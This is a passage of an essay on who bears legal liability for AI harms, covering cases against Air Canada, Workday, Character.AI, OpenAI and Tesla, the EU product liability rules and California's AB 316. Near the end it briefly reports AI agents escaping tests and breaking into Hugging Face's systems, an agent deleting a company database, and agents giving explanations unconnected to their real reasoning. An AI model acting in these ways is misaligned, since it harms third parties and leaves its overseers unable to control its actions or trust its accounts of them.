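Other disagreements are about facts, including how much a particular fix reduces the risk, whether companies take more care when they expect to pay, and whether liability drives useful products off the market. Incident reports and insurance claims could help answer these questions for common accidents. They will be much less useful for catastrophes, so people will have to decide how cautious to be without knowing the probability, and that decision partly depends on values too.

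People who mainly want victims to get compensation don't necessarily have to favor lawsuits. Coleman points out that New Zealand has given up tort law for many ordinary accidents. In principle, a government could fine a company enough to make it careful while a public fund or insurer paid the victim.

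## How courts and statutes divide responsibility now

Judges have mostly handled AI cases under laws about careless statements, discriminatory hiring and defective products. In the best-known cases, Air Canada blamed its chatbot, Workday blamed the employers that use its software, OpenAI blamed a user, and Tesla blamed a driver. These arguments have had limited success, but several of the cases are unfinished.

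### Deployers: Air Canada and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. It replied that a passenger could buy a normal ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. But another page of the site explained that the airline gave no reductions after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

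In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada was responsible for information from its chatbot because the chatbot was part of its website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission".

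Rivers found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

A small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning should apply widely because it doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked. Air Canada never explained how it worked. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the program may have been quite simple.

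In the Georgia case *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a state judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist soon found that the claim was untrue. The journalist had reasons to doubt the answer, whereas Moffatt was asking an airline about its own fares. A general warning will probably protect the developer of a general-purpose chatbot more than it protects a business whose chatbot answers questions about what it sells.

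### Suppliers: Workday and the employers

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. All of them turned him down, often within minutes, according to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent*. Mobley is Black, is over 40 and has a disability. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

American employment discrimination laws apply to an employer and to "any agent" of the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of a federal court in California, dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him continue with claims of disparate impact, which means that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage whether or not anybody intended it. On Mobley's account, Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, not just applying the employers' criteria,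 so Workday could be the employers' agent.

An agent normally works under the control of the person who appoints it, but an employer can't inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang thinks employers have enough control because they can reconfigure the software, switch off a feature, overrule a result or end the contract. Most software customers can do these things, so that test alone would make many software companies agents. Chang therefore also asks how much the software contributes to the decision. A company that scores applications could be an agent, but one that only stores them would not be.

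The case has grown since 2024. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. In June 2026 she ruled on claims under California's discrimination law. Workday argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Lin rejected this because California law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in the discrimination.

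Workday also argues that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive reports, but Lin disagreed. She then refused to let Workday appeal before the case ended, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim and that the other proposed groups could include millions. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and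 at nearly 500 that hadn't.

That comparison doesn't show much, since most applicants anywhere are rejected or hear nothing. Comparing the scores of older and younger applicants would be far more informative. But Workday says that the data the applicants' lawyers obtained don't include ages, and that their expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

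Employers would still face liability if Mobley won. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, warns that employers still make most hiring decisions and will probably remain targets for lawsuits. An applicant might be able to sue both the employer and the software vendor, which would help applicants when the employer had no way to examine the tool it bought.

### Developers: is a chatbot a product?

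Strict liability for defects normally applies to products, not to services or ideas. Someone harmed by a chatbot therefore has an easier case if the chatbot counts as a product, because they may not have to prove the developer was careless.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to fictional personalities. That October, she sued the company, its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. Saunders-Medina notes that her claims included strict product liability, negligence and violation of Florida's unfair trade practices law.

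Character Technologies argued that the app was a service and that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

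The distinction between design and ideas is sensible but will be hard to apply. A developer's training decisions affect what a chatbot tells a distressed teenager, so the same reply can both express an idea and result from a design choice. No higher court reviewed Conway's approach, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

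*Raine v. OpenAI* raises a similar question about ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in a California court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. They claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence and rushed its safety testing, and that the chatbot discussed suicide with Adam instead of ending the conversations.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. Its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred all users from getting around its safeguards or using it for self-harm. OpenAI also cited a term against relying on the output as the only source of truth. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help.

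The number of warnings is relevant to whether the product was reasonably safe. The argument based on the terms of use looks weaker. Under California law, a manufacturer generally has to allow for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI could foresee that teenagers would use ChatGPT without asking their parents. Minors can also cancel most contracts. A court may still reduce compensation if it thinks a user was partly at fault, but it would have to consider the user's age and state of mind.

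Saunders-Medina summarises a discussion in which experts expected courts to demand more of developers, including designing models to limit foreseeable misuse and monitoring them after release. If courts do that, a usage policy that a company doesn't enforce will be a poor defence. It might help the other side by showing that the company knew about the danger.

### Manufacturer and driver: the Tesla verdict

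On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

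In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided that McGee was 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts Tesla has to pay each plaintiff, and the full losses can be calculated from those amounts and Tesla's 33% share.

| | Benavides's estate | Angulo | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | about $59.1 million | $70.0 million | about $129.1 million |
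| Tesla's 33% | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| McGee's 67% | about $39.6 million | $46.9 million | about $86.5 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.6 million |

The jury's division of fault didn't reduce the punitive damages, because these are meant to punish a defendant for its own behaviour. Punitive damages make up 82% of what Tesla owes. Tesla doesn't have to cover McGee's share of the victims' losses, because Florida has largely abolished joint liability. McGee settled with the victims before the trial. Without the punitive award, they would have received a third of their losses from Tesla, plus whatever McGee had paid them.

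Tesla told Michigan Public (2025) that it would end up paying far less because of a pretrial agreement between the two sides. Tesla read the agreement as limiting punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, or about $128 million, which would bring its total to about $170 million. The victims' lawyers said the limit was three times the full compensation, or about $387 million, so the $200 million in punitive damages could stand.

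Judge Beth Bloom upheld the whole verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to cancel the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

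The victims had argued that the car was defective because it lacked a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business and insurance groups reply that none of these was standard in 2019. They add that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that braking for more kinds of hazard can make a car stop for dangers that aren't there. They argue that if adding one safety feature makes a company liable for leaving out others, companies will add fewer.

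False alarms are a real engineering objection, but what other manufacturers did shouldn't settle the question. In 1932 Learned Hand, the judge behind the Hand formula, held tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radios, although few owners did at the time, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. AI companies will probably also argue that they followed standard practice, and their industry has had much less time to develop standards.

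The verdict also shows that a manufacturer can be liable even when the user is mostly to blame. Comparing it with Vasquez's conviction after the Uber crash is a little unfair, since one case was civil and the other criminal. Still, the Miami jury considered both the distracted driver's conduct and what the company should have done about distracted drivers.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

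From 9 December 2026, a revised Product Liability Directive replaces EU rules dating from 1985. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly covers software and AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. A judge in Europe therefore won't have to decide, as Conway did, whether an app is a product.

When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. Under the old rules, a company could avoid liability if the defect had probably not existed when it first sold the product. That defence was reasonable for a product like a ladder, but it would have excused many software defects.

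Victims must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss, but the directive makes this easier. If a victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply with that order, if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

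If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, once the victim shows that it is likely. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict that defence. Developers of frontier models will want to use this defence.

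The directive also imposes joint liability, so an injured European in Angulo's position could collect full damages from the manufacturer, even if a driver was mostly to blame.

The directive only covers certain losses, however, and only people can claim, not companies.

| What happens | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Defective software injures someone | Yes |
| A defective chatbot contributes to a mental illness | Yes, if doctors recognise the illness |
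| A defective agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| An agent deletes a company's database, as at PocketOS | No |
| A biased hiring tool rejects an applicant | No |
| A chatbot's wrong answer makes a passenger overpay | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The EU's member countries had two years to put the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do so in December 2025. If a country is late, its residents generally can't rely on the directive to sue a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so an AI model already on sale by then stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

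A second measure, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of the people the first leaves out. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for fault-based claims, including those about discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company had broken a relevant duty, a court could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output.

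In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. Many governments and companies thought it unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the new product rules. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, objected that large technology companies would benefit from the remaining legal uncertainty. If an AI system harms someone without injuring them or damaging their property, their claim now depends on ordinary national law, and the 27 member states differ on what a victim has to prove.

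### California's AB 316 and proposals in Congress

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses the argument that Rivers found remarkable. Under this law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law alone doesn't make anybody liable. A victim must still prove the case, and the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that somebody else was at fault or that nobody could have foreseen what happened. In a negligence case, that last argument may achieve much the same result as the one companies can no longer use, that the AI acted on its own.

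The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, might close that gap. Besides its regulatory powers, it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer. If this means strict liability, a developer could be liable even if nobody had foreseen the harm.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide, so people like Garcia and the Raines wouldn't have to argue in each state that they are products.

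### How contracts move the losses

Courts and statutes determine who must pay the victim, but companies often use contracts to allocate the final loss among themselves, mainly through three kinds of clause.

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. It helps prevent harm if the developer enforces it, and it lets the developer blame a customer who broke it, as OpenAI did in the Raine case.

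A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. OpenAI's consumer terms in the United States have set the limit at $100 or the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Suppose a shop pays $20,000 a year for an AI assistant under a contract with a similar cap, and a flaw in the model leads to a leak that costs the shop $1 million. The shop can recover at most 2% of its loss from the supplier, even if the supplier was entirely at fault.

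An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. Since 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI and others have promised to defend business customers whom copyright owners sue over AI-generated content. Developers can predict these claims fairly well, and the risk of being sued was discouraging customers. Promises to pay when a model discriminates against an applicant or injures somebody are harder to get. Fellows advises employers to check what their suppliers promise about bias testing, whether they offer an indemnity, and whether the employer may audit the tool.

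Small customers rarely have the bargaining power to get such terms, and an indemnity protects them only if the company that gave it can pay. That company could be a start-up with a few months of cash. Insurance may not cover the loss either. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

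A contract can't normally take away the rights of people who never signed it. The EU directive also prevents manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person. But the car rental businesses that PocketOS supplied may have nobody to claim from. They probably had no contract with Anthropic, Cursor or Railway, and their claims against PocketOS depend on its terms. American courts are also reluctant to compensate outsiders for purely financial losses.

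### A modified open-weight model

Suppose one company publishes a model's weights for free. A second company retrains the model to give medical advice and sells it to a clinic. The model then recommends a dangerous dose, which injures a patient.

Under the EU directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as its manufacturer. The second company is therefore the obvious defendant, but it can escape liability if the defect was in a part that its modification didn't affect. This exception is easier to apply to a car with new brakes and an old steering fault than to a retrained model, because retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways that nobody intended, and experts may be unable to say which part of the network produced the dose.

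The first company might not be liable at all, because the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption clearly protects a volunteer, but it is much less clear whether it protects a large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its other services, or one whose licence forbids certain uses. If the exemption applies, a company that builds the free model into its own product is liable for the model's defects too.

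American law has no special rule for this case. AB 316 applies to everyone who developed or modified the model, but it only stops them from blaming the AI. The patient would have to show that the original developer was careless or supplied a defective product, and the developer would reply that the retraining broke the connection between its work and the injury. The best evidence would be results from the same safety tests run before and after the retraining. The second company would be wise to keep these results, because without them it may be unable to show that the fault was there when it downloaded the model.

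### An agent that nobody instructed

The law is also unsettled when an agent does something nobody asked for. Reed and colleagues distinguish the goal a person sets from the means the agent chooses. The person's goal may have been harmless, and the developer never intended the agent to pursue it that way.

Employers have to pay for mistakes their employees make at work. Companies sometimes compare AI agents to employees, but the comparison doesn't fit existing law very well because an agent isn't a legal person and can't be negligent. Treating the agent as a machine doesn't solve the problem either. Reed and colleagues point out that responsibility for a machine's failure usually depends on whether someone could foresee the failure and what precautions they took.

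Contracts that agents make are easier to deal with. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a Claude agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law under which whoever uses an automated system is responsible for its transactions, unless the other side knew or should have known that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under this rule, the operator would normally have to pay for the fish, because the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake. Someone who talked the agent into giving away a games console would have a much weaker claim to keep it.

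This rule works because the other party chose to deal with the agent. Hugging Face made no such choice when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in 2026. If Hugging Face sued in California, OpenAI couldn't argue that the models had acted autonomously, but it could argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. The reported warnings from OpenAI's staff would weaken that argument. It will be weaker still for the next company, because the industry now knows that agents can escape from tests. In Europe, the new directive wouldn't help Hugging Face because it doesn't compensate companies. The SAFE AI Act's liability clause seems to fit the case best, but it is only a draft.

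When a customer gives the agent its task, several companies may share the fault. In regulation, Reed and colleagues would still hold the organisation using the agent mainly responsible, but would also consider what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. A court could divide compensation similarly, much as the jury did between Tesla and McGee.

The jury in Miami had only two parties to compare, and one of them could testify about what he had been doing. An AI agent can give plausible reasons for its decision, but Reed and colleagues warn that these may have no connection with how it reached that decision. A court would therefore have to rely on logs of what the agent did and what each company allowed it to do. In most cases the defendants will hold those logs, and the victim will need a court order to see them.
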